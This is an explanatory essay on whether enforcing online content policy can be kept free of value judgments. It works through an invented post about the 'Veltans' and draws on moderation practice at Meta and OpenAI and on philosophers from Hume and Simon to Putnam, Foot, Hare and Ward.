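# Can the enforcement of content policy be separated from value judgment?

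## What the separation claim says and how a content rule is enforced

Content moderation is deciding which posts, images and AI outputs people may publish or see on an online service. A company writes a content policy, a set of rules on what it allows, and people and programs enforce it. They decide whether each item breaks a rule and act on that decision, for example by deleting the item or showing it to fewer people. There is too much content for staff to read it all. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes applying its policies to billions of pieces of content in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would rely more on AI and less on the outside firms that supply human reviewers.

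How much of this work a machine should do depends partly on whether the work requires value judgments. A value judgment is a judgment that something is good, bad, acceptable or worth its downsides, rather than a judgment of fact. According to the separation claim, only humans make value judgments in moderation, which they do by writing the rules, and the enforcing system only checks whether an item breaks those rules.

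Several people and companies with experience in the field hold some form of this view. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later led trust and safety at OpenAI, divided moderation into "values" and "the actual classification task" in a Harvard talk that Iyer (2024) published in *Transcript*. Willner thinks that people argue too much about values and that platforms fail mainly at classification. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a model that reads any policy a developer gives it and sorts content accordingly. OpenAI writes that the developer always decides what policy to use. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), imagines humans working out the rules while machines implement them and send the hard cases back to humans. Other practitioners reject the division. Michael Ong,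 who works in trust and safety, argues in *Mapping the Ethical Dimensions of Trust & Safety Work* that every moderation decision and every detection rule "encodes a hidden value judgment".

### One post, from rule to appeal

Suppose a platform user posts a photograph of street cleaners on the morning after a festival, with the caption "Thank heaven for the Veltans. Somebody has to pick up after us." Veltans are an invented immigrant group, many of whom work as cleaners in the city. Another user reports the post for degrading Veltans. The caption may present them as people fit for clearing away other people's rubbish, mock the locals who dropped it, or simply thank the cleaners.

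The platform's rule forbids content that "degrades people on the basis of nationality". Real policies use the same verb. TikTok, for example, has defined hate speech as speech that attacks, threatens, dehumanises or degrades people because of characteristics such as religion or caste. "Degrading" is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. Companies mix such words with plainer ones. Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the rule on attacks against groups, bans comparisons of people to insects or bacteria, which a reader can spot without much moral reflection. It also bans "harmful stereotypes". One of its examples, describing Dalits (the group at the bottom of the Indian caste order) as menial labourers, comes close to the caption about the Veltans. At this stage, the company's policy team decides which harms to act against and how to word the rule.

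A rule stated only in general terms would leave each reviewer to interpret it. Willner recalled that when Facebook first sent nudity review to contractors in India, the rules listed particular things to remove and anything else that was sexually explicit, and the reviewers began taking down photographs of people kissing and holding hands. Companies therefore issue guidance with worked examples. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) described training materials in which Meta marked hypothetical posts "Allow" or "Remove". Some of the distinctions are very fine. Reviewers were to leave up a statement that migrants are no better than vomit, but remove one that Muslims make the speaker want to throw up, because in the second the speaker claims that a group causes sickness.

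Under the invented platform's guidance, reviewers remove a post that presents a group as fit only for menial work and allow one that reports what jobs people do. This partly replaces the evaluative word "degrading" with a descriptive proxy, an observable feature that stands in for it, although reviewers must still interpret "fit only for". Someone has decided what counts as degrading in these cases, and that person may be a trainer or an operations manager who had no part in writing the policy. Guidance can also be wrong. After The Intercept published its story, a Meta spokesman said that the company had made an error in one example marked "Allow", a derogatory remark under a photograph of a 17-year-old girl, and had meant it to show a post that reviewers should remove. On Meta's account, a reviewer who followed the guidance would have allowed a remark that the company meant to prohibit.

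The labelled examples come next. A classifier is a program that assigns an item to a category, usually by giving it a score. To build one in the traditional way, a company collects thousands of posts and asks annotators, who may be people or models, to label them. An annotator may answer whether a feature is present (does the post link a nationality with cleaning work?), which gives a descriptive label, or whether the post breaks the rule, which gives a normative label. Suppose five annotators saw an earlier post much like this one, three called it degrading and two did not, and the company recorded the majority's answer. Each annotator made a decision about the post, and the company made another when it chose to follow the majority.

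The classifier gives the Veltan caption a score of 0.7. OpenAI explains that a traditional classifier like this one is not given the policy, but infers a boundary from what the posts marked as violations have in common. Willner says such a score means only that a post resembles others that people have marked, with no argument about why. Nobody makes a new decision at this point. The score reflects what the annotators decided, along with anything the program has wrongly generalised from their decisions. Newer systems take the policy text and the post together and return a verdict with reasons, but they also depend partly on human labels. OpenAI modelled its release on an internal tool that it had trained by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts.

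A score has no effect on a post until someone decides what should follow from it. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a person, according to the company's page *How enforcement technology works* (2022). The threshold is the score above which a system acts. If the invented platform deletes posts at 0.9 and sends them to reviewers at 0.6, the caption goes to a reviewer, but if it deletes at 0.65, the caption is deleted. A lower threshold produces more false positives (permitted items treated as violations) and a higher one produces more false negatives (violations left alone), so whoever sets the threshold is choosing which kind of mistake to risk more. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly made such a choice in January 2025, when he said the company would tune its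 filters to require "much higher confidence" before removing anything, as quoted in Kayyali's *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (2025).

The post joins a queue, and someone has also chosen its order. Meta ranks items for human review by how much harm they could lead to, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, reviewers sometimes receive extra context, since a word that is a slur from one speaker can be self-empowering from another. They can also pass a post up to specialists. On the invented platform, the reviewer opens the account and finds that the author is Veltan. The guidance does not cover this, so the reviewer has discretion (room left by a rule to choose between outcomes) and chooses to remove the post. The author appeals, and a second reviewer decides whether that choice stands.

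Meta says its technology can learn from each human decision, so one reviewer's interpretation of "degrades" may become a training example for the next classifier.

### Three versions of the claim

With the stages in view, the separation claim turns out to contain at least three different statements:

- (a) The enforcing system has no values of its own. The software has no standing tendency to favour some outcomes over others, apart from the rule in force.
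- (b) Applying a given rule needs no value judgment. Whoever or whatever does the applying, it is enough to know what the rule says and what the item contains.
- (c) An observer can trace every value judgment in the outcome to a human authorised to make it.

Version (a) describes a piece of software, version (b) a task, and version (c) a chain of responsibility, so one could be true while another is false. This happens under some small changes to the example.

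Suppose the platform drops the word "degrades" and instead removes any post in which the name of a nationality appears with a phrase from a list, such as "pick up after" or "scrub the floors". A simple matching program can enforce this rule. The program has no preferences, and matching strings of letters requires no moral thought, so (a) and (b) are true. But if an engineer copied the list from an old web forum and nobody responsible for policy ever looked at it, the judgment that these phrases degrade people comes from a stranger, and (c) is false.

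Now suppose the policy team studies and approves the list, and a language model does the matching. Training has made this model more protective of some nationalities than of others. As long as it matches accurately, the list determines the result and that bias has no effect. In this case (a) is false, while (b) and (c) are true.

In the final case, the rule has its original wording again, and a simple program forwards every post that names a nationality to a policy director, whom the company has appointed to decide which of those posts degrade people. The program has no leanings and the director has the authority, so (a) and (c) are true. Version (b) is false, at least on the ordinary understanding that calling a caption degrading already criticizes it.

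The pipeline that handled the Veltan post is harder to judge because it is unclear what "authorised" covers. The company hired the annotators to label posts, so in one sense it authorised all five of them. It did not ask them to settle what "degrading" means for everyone who uses the platform, but their three-to-two vote helped to do so. Defenders of (c) have to say whether permission to label posts includes permission to decide what "degrading" means.

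Public statements of the claim rely on different versions of it. Willner comes close to asserting (b), but he openly gives up (a) when he tells his audience that language models are going to have biases. OpenAI's remark about the developer expresses part of (c), since it identifies who chooses the policy, but it leaves open what the model contributes when the policy's wording doesn't settle a case. Schneier's proposal needs (b) only for easy cases, but it assumes that the machine can tell which cases are hard. A machine could miss a hard case such as the Veltan caption, which looks easy if read as plain thanks. In its 2026 account, Meta keeps the most "nuanced" decisions for people but also credits its new systems with a better grasp of cultural nuance, so nuance alone cannot determine which decisions need a person.

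Ong's denial bears mostly on (b) and (c). If a detection rule contains a value judgment that its makers did not notice, nobody with authority considered it. His own example is the calibration of hate-speech classifiers, which he describes as an implicit determination of what a community can bear. Zuckerberg's announcement shows that such a determination can also be explicit and attributed to a named person, so these judgments are commonly hidden but perhaps don't have to be. The law professor Kate Klonick makes a different criticism, which does not contradict any of the three versions. She told The Intercept that drawing lines in content moderation "was always a political enterprise". A believer in separation can agree completely, since the claim assigns the drawing of lines to humans.

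### Why people want the separation

One reason to keep values out of enforcement is equal treatment. Two people who post the same caption should get the same result, regardless of who is on shift. Willner described twelve full-time Facebook employees who had spent a year reporting child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports. Asked to sort images without talking to each other, they agreed about 40% of the time on which to report. If experienced staff disagree that often on what Willner called intuitively the easiest thing to agree on, reviewers who rely on their own consciences are unlikely to apply a rule about degrading captions consistently. Even Ong grants that uniform application makes rules clear and resists manipulation, though he adds that it produces injustice when it ignores circumstances.

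People also need to know in advance what they may say. In a statement on moderation, TikTok (2026) says it wants everyone to know what its guidelines are and how it applies them. A Veltan comedian planning a series of captions can work with a strict or a lax rule, but hardly with one whose meaning changes from one reviewer to the next. Ong cites research which found that users who saw enforcement as arbitrary or inconsistent lost trust in the platform, whether or not the decision was right.

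Separation also helps accountability, because critics can examine values that are written down. Klonick and others could criticise Meta's rules of January 2025 line by line, and Joel Kaplan, the executive who announced the changes, had to defend them. By contrast, Willner observed that a reviewer who made a thousand decisions yesterday almost certainly cannot explain any one of them today. Partly for this reason, Willner would accept a biased model over a changing workforce. Engineers can study one fixed set of biases, while at a firm like Airbnb the outsourced staff, and so their biases, turned over about every nine months. He also expects better classification to bring more conflict over values, because what a rule says matters more once a platform can carry it out. People who want those conflicts to happen in public therefore have a reason to favour separation.

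The strongest reason for the separation is that it restrains reviewers from imposing their own morals. People disagree about morals, and Schneier is right that no factual answer will end the disagreement on many of the questions that content rules touch. A reviewer's idea of decency has no more authority than that of a stranger in another country, but only the reviewer can delete the other's post. Using a single model would make the problem larger, because one view of what degrades people would govern billions of posts. Willner admits that it is unnatural and draining for a reviewer to "put on another morality", but calls this the heart of the job. On this view, a good enforcer is like a judge who applies a statute that he would have voted against.

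These reasons support different versions of the claim. Equal treatment rules out a system that favours some nationalities, but not one that applies its values equally to everyone. Predictability also allows such a system if users can learn its values. Accountability requires (c). Restraint requires (b) or (c), because the enforcer must either make no moral choices or make only those that someone with a mandate has already made. So a platform could give up (a), as Willner does, and keep most of what makes separation attractive.

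### Two earlier forms of the idea

Computer scientists drew a similar line in the 1970s. An operating system divides a machine's processor and memory among programs, and its innermost part is called the kernel. The designers of Hydra, an experimental operating system that Levin and colleagues described in 1975, made it a principle to separate mechanism from policy. A mechanism is a capacity to do something, such as pausing one program and starting another, and a policy is a rule for when to use it, such as which program should run next. Hydra's kernel consisted "(almost) entirely of mechanisms", and its designers showed how software outside the kernel could set policy for scheduling, paging (moving data in and out of fast memory) and protection (controlling which programs may use which objects). They wanted people to be able to try new policies without rebuilding the kernel. OpenAI's model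 follows the same plan, with each developer supplying a policy.

The main objection is that the policy decisions left in the kernel, the exceptions covered by the word "almost", still involve a value judgment about fairness. Levin and colleagues explained that these decisions served only to arbitrate between conflicting requests for physical resources, and only as far as guaranteeing fairness required. But when two programs request the same memory, an equal split and a split according to need can each be considered fair, and the kernel has to implement one of them.

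Mechanisms also limit which policies are possible. If a classifier reads captions but has no information about who wrote them, a policy team can't use it to let Veltans joke about themselves while stopping others from mocking them, even if the written rule makes that distinction. *Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2005) makes the related point that the internet's stakeholders have conflicting interests and each tries to favour its own, so designers of the technical architecture have to take that contest into account. Neither difficulty refutes version (c). Hydra's designers acknowledged their decision about fairness as their own and explained it.

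Herbert Simon had applied a similar division to human organisations a generation earlier, in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). Simonsen (1994) explains in *Herbert A. Simon* that the book breaks every decision into value premises, which concern what ought to be, "however certain", and factual premises, which concern what is, "however conjectural". Simon's example is a park foreman choosing between mowing, planting and mending roads. The values are standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreation, which come from the legislature and from society. The facts are budgets, work methods and unit costs. Authority joins the two when a subordinate accepts a superior's decision as a premise of his own choices without deliberating on whether it is expedient. A content reviewer with a policy manual fits this description well. Simon also wrote that training may indoctrinate employees in the values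 by which to decide, so subordinates can hold values too. This arrangement gives up (a) to secure (c).

Simon conceded that analyzing a decision into means and ends does not successfully separate its factual elements from its value elements, because ends form a hierarchy in which each goal is a means to some higher one. To address this, he described the decision in three steps: listing the possible strategies, working out the consequences of each, and comparing those sets of consequences. Value judgment enters only at the third step, after knowledge has been used to work out the consequences.

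Critics doubted that value judgments could be kept separate. *Science and values of administration* (1960) argued that no applied science of administration is neutral, because it has to postulate a value, and whoever acts on it must also accept the further values that emerge as each action leads to a new situation. *Are proverbs really so bad?* reviews a broader complaint, that Simon's positivism led scholars of public administration to ignore value-laden issues. Dubnick (2018), in *Demons, Spirits, and Elephants*, describes public administration theorists as preoccupied for half a century with defending the field against that outlook. The broader complaint is about what scholars chose to study, and Simon could be right about the structure of decisions even if his followers neglected the role of values in them.

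The foreman's case also illustrates the more fundamental 1960 argument. Suppose the budget covers either mowing the football pitch or planting the flower beds, and the legislature has asked for both recreation and a good appearance. Under Simon's criterion of efficiency, the foreman should choose whichever option achieves more of the organisation's objectives at equal cost, but the criterion gives no way to weigh recreation against appearance. Simon acknowledged this in a passage that Simonsen quotes, writing that the criterion "neither solves nor avoids this problem of comparability". The foreman can ask the legislature or weigh the two himself. Reviewers face the same choice whenever a policy protects two things. Meta bans dehumanising speech and may allow satire that mocks it, so a reviewer who cannot tell whether a caption mocks the Veltans or the people who look down on them has to decide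 whether wrongly removing it or wrongly allowing it would be worse.

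## Facts, values and what it means for a decision to be value-laden

Version (b) of the separation claim, that applying a given rule needs no value judgment, makes sense only if value judgments differ from judgments of fact. Discussions of the difference usually start from a principle that philosophers attribute to the eighteenth-century writer David Hume, that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives a more exact version, that any non-trivial valid argument for an evaluative conclusion must have evaluative content in its premises. Whether Hume held this is disputed, and *Hume on is and Ought* (1962) answers that he did not. The fact that a caption describes Veltans as picking up rubbish does not by itself establish whether anyone should delete it. The conclusion that someone should delete it needs a further premise,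 such as "platforms should delete captions that degrade people".

In *The Language of Morals*, the philosopher R. M. Hare (1952) treated a decision as an argument with two premises. The major premise is a principle of conduct, such as "never say what is false", and the minor premise states what a person would in fact be doing by acting in a certain way. The claim that enforcement can be separated from value judgment has the same structure, with a policy team supplying the principle and the enforcing system reporting the facts about the post.

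However, Hume's principle does not guarantee that this division works, because it implies that some premise must contain a value but does not specify which one. If the minor premise is "this caption degrades Veltans", and "degrades" is partly evaluative, the reviewer who supplies that premise also supplies some of the value.

### Putnam's two claims

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the idea that every judgment is either factual or evaluative. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002), he first distinguishes a distinction from a dichotomy. He accepts that ethical judgments differ from other judgments, much as chemical judgments differ from judgments outside chemistry. An ordinary distinction like this has a limited range, so it is no surprise when it fails to apply, whereas a dichotomy is supposed to sort every meaningful judgment. People who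 believe in a fact/value dichotomy also tend to assume that everything on the "fact" side is of a single kind and that everything on the "value" side is beyond rational argument.

Putnam's case against the dichotomy is largely historical. Hume took a fact to be something a person could have a sense impression of. Since nobody can picture vice as they can picture an apple, he concluded that there was no fact about vice. The logical positivists, who dominated much of the philosophy of science in the early twentieth century, began with a similar view, but it was hard to keep because physics and biology refer to things like electrons and bacteria, which are not observable in the positivists' sense. By 1938 Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, allowed terms for such things into science as long as the whole theory containing them helped to predict experience. Putnam argues that this concession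 removed the narrow notion of fact that had excluded ethics.

This damages the separation claim less than the title of Putnam's book suggests. A modest distinction between facts and values is enough to classify "the caption contains the word 'Veltans'" as factual and "it is wrong to mock cleaners" as evaluative. But Putnam's argument is a problem for a defender who assumes that every question a reviewer faces must be one or the other, because "does this degrade Veltans?" may be both.

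Putnam's second claim is that inquiry into facts itself relies on values. Scientists choose between hypotheses partly by judging their coherence, simplicity and plausibility, and he counts these as judgments about how people ought to reason. Carnap tried for years to replace such judgments with an algorithm for selecting hypotheses, but failed. Nobody can check these "epistemic values" independently, because the claim that simpler and more coherent theories have turned out better rests on historical records, and people use the same criteria to decide which records to trust.

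A content reviewer relies on epistemic values too. The reviewer of the festival post concluded from the author's account that the author was Veltan. A hostile stranger could have built a false profile to mock Veltans, but the reviewer preferred the simpler explanation. Bergström (2002), in *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, disputes Putnam's earlier writings, arguing that factual statements do not presuppose values. But the separation claim can survive even if Putnam is right. Putnam says that epistemic values serve a different concern from ethical ones, the "right description of the world". People who want to restrain reviewers are worried about reviewers' morals, and few would object to a preference for simple explanations.

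Putnam also warns against using "that's a value judgment" as a "discussion-stopper". He thinks people can give better and worse reasons for their values, even when they never reach agreement. If he is right, a removal is not arbitrary just because it involves a value judgment. The person who posted the content can still argue on appeal that the reviewer judged badly.

### A rule against rudeness

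The British philosopher Philippa Foot thought she had found a case where an evaluative conclusion does follow from a factual premise. Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, observed that "rude" expresses mild condemnation but that people can use it only where a certain description applies. Her argument concerns two statements:

- O: this behaviour causes offence by indicating lack of respect.
- R: this behaviour is rude.

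Foot thought that no one can accept O and deny R. If someone accepts O but says the behaviour is not rude, we will ask him what would be. He might answer that walking slowly up to a front door is rude, even though he doesn't think it offends anybody. He is then no longer talking about rudeness, just as someone who calls a wooden chair a pile of hay is no longer talking about hay. So it is inconsistent to assert O and deny R. If that is enough for O to entail R, then Hume's principle has a counterexample.

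The only way out Foot allowed is to reject the whole practice of judging behaviour as polite or rude, and refuse to discuss it. Once a person accepts the question "Is this rude?", he cannot decide for himself what counts as evidence, or withhold the answer because he feels no disapproval.

Suppose a platform bans rude posts. By taking the job, its reviewers have agreed to ask whether posts are rude. If Foot is right, two reviewers who agree that a post causes offence by indicating lack of respect must also agree that it is rude, whatever their own feelings about manners. Their conclusion is evaluative, but they have added no value of their own, because the word the policy team chose is already condemnatory. Foot made a related point about law, that terms of approval and disapproval would not be legal terms if individuals could apply them without regard to any recognised authority.

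The difficulty is establishing O. Foot noted that some behaviour is disrespectful by nature, like pushing a man out of the way, and some only by convention, like keeping a hat on in someone else's house. On a platform with users in many countries, the conventions conflict. Calling an older stranger by her first name may be friendly in one place and insulting in another. A reviewer who knows both conventions still has to know which one the platform applies, and "no rude posts" doesn't specify which.

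Hare denied that O commits anyone to condemnation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he replied in 1963 that arguments of the same form give absurd results when the conclusion contains an ethnic slur. The encyclopedia restates his reply with the word "lewd":

- This is an overt sexual display.
- So it is lewd.
- So it is bad in a certain way.

If both steps are valid, anyone who accepts that a dance is an overt sexual display must accept that something is bad about it. But many people accept the description and see nothing bad in the dance. At most, they must grant that it is lewd in some neutral sense, perhaps with scare quotes around the word. The same should then hold for "rude". Hare (1963) accused philosophers who tie moral judgments to a fixed content of making "verbal legislation do the work of moral thought".

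The reply has a gap, because someone's refusal to call the dance lewd does not show that it isn't lewd. The encyclopedia suggests that such a person may resemble someone who won't say about prunes what she has already said about dried plums, even though prunes are dried plums. Foot had rejected that comparison for "rude", because a person who avoids the word may be rejecting a practice of praise and blame, which nobody does by avoiding the word "prune". Still, Hare needed to show that the description can be true while the evaluative statement is false, and neither point settles whether it can.

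Hare later gave a different example, which Putnam discusses. A boy hit a classmate who had spat in his face, and when the teacher called this rude, the boy cheerfully agreed. Hare concluded that a person can call an act rude without evaluating it negatively. Putnam answered that the boy may have thought rudeness was bad but that his classmate deserved it. If calling an act rude did not count against it, there would be no more need to say that rudeness is sometimes right than to say that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant.

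Hare's view has much the same consequence for the platform as Foot's. A reviewer can treat "rude" as a label for posts that meet certain conditions, leave the condemnation to the rule, and remove a post he privately enjoys. Hare and Foot disagree about whether condemnation is part of the word's meaning, but on either view the reviewer needs no moral opinion of his own, provided that a description such as O captures when the word applies. John McDowell doubted that a value word always has such a description. Putnam's answer to Hare complicates the drafting of the rule. A flat ban on rude posts covers deserved rudeness too, so the policy team has already decided that it makes no difference whether rudeness is deserved. A ban on "unjustifiably rude" posts would leave that judgment to each reviewer.

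A ban on lewd posts is harder to apply because more people reject the morality behind the word. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong with sexual display could read "lewd" in a neutral sense and remove every overt display, but somebody has to decide that this is what the rule means. If he applied the word only to posts he disapproved of, he would remove almost nothing. He could also try to judge as the people who wrote the rule would, but he would have to imagine a morality he doesn't share and guess how far it extends. Such guesses can be badly wrong, as when Facebook's early contractors removed photographs of kissing as "sexually explicit".

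### Four ways for a removal to involve values

If scientific reasoning depends on values and common adjectives carry them, perhaps every decision is value-laden, and it is trivial to find that content moderation is too. The philosopher of science Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, accepts that the claim is trivial for science as a whole. For example, societies spend more on diseases that affect humans than on diseases that affect koalas, and nobody thinks this is a discovery about scientific method. She avoids triviality by examining particular choices and distinguishing four ways a choice can relate to non-epistemic values. The philosopher Longino similarly recommends asking "which values and whose values" play a role in science, instead of whether social values do.

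A reviewer's decision to remove the Veltan post shows all four of Ward's relations. The reviewer's guidance did not cover authors from the group concerned.

**Values as justifying reasons.** A value may justify the choice. The removal is value-laden in this sense if, for instance, the importance of protecting immigrants from contempt supports it. For Ward, the value must actually support the removal, so it is not enough for the reviewer to mention the value afterwards.

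**Values as motivating reasons.** A value may motivate a choice without justifying it. Ward describes a man who becomes a vegetarian to fit in with his friends, although concern for animals and the climate would justify the change. The reviewer may have acted out of sympathy for Veltans or to avoid an argument with a supervisor.

**Values as causes.** Values can influence a choice without being the chooser's motive. In Ward's example, a mother who wants to save money lists the ten cheapest dogs at a shelter, and her son picks the cutest one on the list. Her thrift affects his choice even though he never thinks about the price. Similarly, the policy team's concern for minorities affects the removal even if the reviewer is thinking only about the end of the shift.

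A decision may be value-laden because it promotes or damages something of value. The removal takes an audience away from the author, and it may spare other Veltans an insult or deprive them of a joke they would have liked.

The last two relations hold for practically every removal. The simple program deletes any post containing a nationality and a listed phrase, but the people who approved the list had values, and each deletion affects someone. Sterkenburg reports in *Values in Machine Learning* that Ward reached the same conclusion about science in an earlier article, calling it "basically tautological" that choices whose errors have practical consequences affect goods in the world. It is therefore true that enforcement can't be separated from values in the sense that it has social causes and effects, but a defender of version (b) can accept this.

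A specific causal claim can still matter. If a language model removes jokes about Veltans more readily than identical jokes about another nationality, and its training caused the difference, this is evidence against version (a) but not against version (b).

Motives have a similar limit. If a reviewer who dislikes Veltans matches posts accurately against an approved list, the rule and the facts still fully justify what he deletes. His hostility becomes dangerous when the wording leaves him a choice, or when he can decide which posts to open first. (Motives are also an awkward category for software. Sterkenburg, writing about learning algorithms, looks for values in the choices of the engineers who design them.)

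Justification bears most directly on versions (b) and (c). Version (b) is true of a removal if the rule's text and the facts about the post are enough to justify it. If the justification also needs a value that the text does not supply, version (b) is false, and version (c) depends on whether someone with authority supplied that value. The Veltan removal seems to need such a value, because the guidance had no rule on whether Veltans may joke about themselves, and the reviewer could defend the removal only by holding that such jokes are harmful enough to forbid. The argument from inductive risk concerns the harm done by accepting a conclusion that may be wrong, and Ward similarly interprets it as a claim about what scientists need in order to justify their choices.

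Sterkenburg notes that Eric Winsberg, who approaches values through decision theory, rejects Ward's scheme as too psychological. That objection is strongest against the scheme's talk of motives and of people possessing values, and weakest against its question of what would justify removing content.

### A test for value judgments

This suggests a test for each stage of enforcement: would two people who agree on the rule's text and all the non-evaluative facts still have grounds to decide differently? If so, the decision probably requires a value judgment beyond those already in the rule; if not, it doesn't.

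The test resembles a view of moral argument that Foot criticised. On Charles Stevenson's theory, as she describes it, two people can agree in all their beliefs and still disagree morally, because the same beliefs produce different attitudes in them. Foot objected that people are not free to decide for themselves what counts as evidence. The test does not assume that either Stevenson or Foot is right, since its result can vary from one rule to another. Two people who apply the list of phrases have no grounds to differ once they agree on which letters the post contains. If Foot is right about "rude", the same is true of two people who agree on O. With the Veltan caption, both reviewers may agree that the author is Veltan, that he meant to amuse other cleaners, and that some readers laughed while others felt humiliated. The rule's text still allows one reviewer to hold that a joke casting Veltans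 as servants degrades them whoever tells it, and the other to hold that people cannot degrade their own group by teasing it.

The test requires "grounds" because people also differ for reasons that justify nothing, such as tiredness. The requirement also deals with an objection that Ward discusses as the "randomizer reply", that scientists could always avoid a value-laden choice by flipping a coin. Two reviewers who each flipped a coin over the caption might well reach different results, but neither would have a ground for the result, and the platform would still have to justify letting a coin decide. Because the test assumes that the two people agree on the facts, it also excludes disputes about evidence, and with them Putnam's epistemic values.

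Its main weakness is that the two people may disagree only about what a word means. The platform's rule protects people "on the basis of nationality". Suppose most Veltans in the city are now citizens of the country they live in. One reviewer takes "nationality" to mean citizenship and concludes that the rule does not protect Veltans as a group, while another takes it to mean national origin and concludes that it does. They agree on the facts and on the rule's wording but decide differently, though neither has judged anything to be good or bad.

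One remedy is to replace the disputed word. If the reviewers replace "nationality" with "citizenship" in one version of the rule and "national origin" in another, they will agree about what each version covers and need only ask the policy team which one it meant. Replacing "degrades" helps less, because the reviewers can agree that the caption presents Veltans as servants and teases them affectionately, but still disagree about whether a post that does both is acceptable.

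Even this remedy is imperfect, because people sometimes choose a definition for its results. If the policy team never considered the question, one reviewer may favour "national origin" because naturalised immigrants need protection as much as foreigners do. Another may favour it because the platform's other rules use the word that way. Both give the same answer to what looks like a question about language, but only the first has made a value judgment.

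## Evaluative words in rules

A platform that bans posts which "degrade" people asks its reviewers to apply a thick concept, a label the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams thought that such concepts are both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether "cruel" applies to an act depends on what happened, such as whether somebody suffered, and if it applies, that is often a reason not to do the act. Williams considered thin concepts such as "wrong" and "good" purely action-guiding. Someone who calls a post "bad" expresses disapproval but reveals almost nothing about its content. Philosophers who believe in objective values can reject how Williams distinguishes the two kinds of concept, since they think that what is good also depends on how the world is, but they can still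 agree that "cruel" describes more than "bad".

Many thick concepts also belong to a particular way of life. "Chaste" is used mainly by people who accept a certain sexual morality, and two societies may understand courage so differently that they have separate concepts of it. A company with users in many countries therefore has to choose whose concept the words in its rules express, even if the dictionary gives only one definition.

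### From "insect" to "gratuitous"

Meta's ban on comparing people to insects is almost entirely descriptive, while its ban on "harmful stereotypes" is much less so. In TikTok's definition of hate speech, "threatens" is more descriptive than "degrades". A post threatens someone if it announces a future harm, but degrading someone doesn't require any particular content. The table roughly orders some typical policy wording from most descriptive to most evaluative.

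| Wording | What has to be true of the post | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| compares people to insects | It likens a person or group to an insect | Almost nothing |
| harassing | It is aimed at someone who does not want it, often repeatedly | How much unwanted attention is too much |
| degrading | It presents people as lower than others in some way | Which ways of presenting people deny them the respect they are owed |
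| exploitative | Somebody gains from another person's weak position | Whether the gain is unfair |
| gratuitous | It shows more violence, nudity or the like than its purpose needs | Whether the purpose is good enough to justify what it shows |

A close-up of a street cleaner's crushed hand is gratuitous on a page that collects gore, but may not be in a report on unsafe machinery. Because the picture is the same in both places, the reviewer has to judge how much the report matters and whether it needs the close-up.

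Evaluative words are often defined using other evaluative words. *Wrongful discrimination* (Willemsen, Degn and colleagues, 2024) quotes a United Nations definition of discrimination as "any unfair treatment or arbitrary distinction" based on characteristics such as race or religion. The list of characteristics is descriptive, but a reader who is unsure whether some treatment was discriminatory still has to decide whether it was unfair.

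### Can a speaker take the condemnation back?

Hare and Foot disagreed about whether condemnation is part of what "rude" means. Philosophers still debate the question, now usually in terms borrowed from linguistics. On the semantic view, "rude" entails something negative, as "bachelor" entails "unmarried". On one common pragmatic view, the negative part is only a conversational implicature, something listeners infer beyond what the speaker literally said. Linguists use the cancellability test to check whether a speaker can disclaim such an inference without contradicting himself. A speaker who says "I ate some of the cookies" suggests that he left a few, but he can add that he doesn't mean to rule out having eaten them all. If he calls Tom a bachelor and adds that he doesn't mean Tom is unmarried, he contradicts himself.

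Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, gave the test to 779 English speakers. Some participants read sentences such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy", with one of six negative adjectives (including "cruel", "selfish" and "manipulative"). Others read similar sentences with one of six positive adjectives, such as "honest" and "generous". Further groups read sentences in which the speaker tried to cancel an ordinary implicature or entailment. All participants rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

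The entailments averaged 7.33, and the two kinds of implicature averaged 2.70 and 3.04. Thick terms averaged 6.64 when they described behaviour and 6.72 when they described character. The thick terms' scores differ significantly from those of both comparison groups, so neither theory predicted them exactly, but they are far closer to the entailments. The entailments also varied. Calling something a lake while declining to say that it consists of water scored 6.10, well below the 8.05 for calling someone's behaviour cruel while declining to say anything negative about it.

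Negative words were harder to cancel than positive ones, with scores of 7.29 versus 5.98 for behaviour and 7.21 versus 6.22 for character. No existing theory had predicted this. The negative words alone did not differ significantly from the entailments.

The same researchers had found the asymmetry a year earlier in a smaller experiment with 205 people. *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (Willemsen and Reuter, 2020) tests three explanations for it. The first was that the negative words were simply stronger, but participants rated the positive words as more positive than the negative words were negative. The second was that people easily think of someone who is too honest, but not of someone so cruel that the cruelty stops being bad. To make such examples less likely to come to mind, the researchers asked how natural it sounded to call an act "courageous, but good" or "rude, but bad".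 The asymmetry remained. The third was that social norms discourage people from using a negative word unless they mean the criticism. Participants agreed more strongly that a speaker who didn't mean the evaluation should have avoided the word when it was negative (6.9) than when it was positive (5.8). If this norm raised the contradiction ratings, they partly measure disapproval of the speaker and overstate how firmly condemnation is part of the word's meaning.

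Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) offer a later explanation in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*. They argue that positive words have a second, more neutral use for conduct that merely meets expectations, such as calling a shopkeeper honest for giving the right change. In their vignettes, participants took a positive word to convey little or no praise when the person had done only what others expected, and a good deal of praise when the person had done more. Negative words have no such neutral use, because people don't expect a minimum amount of cruelty from each other.

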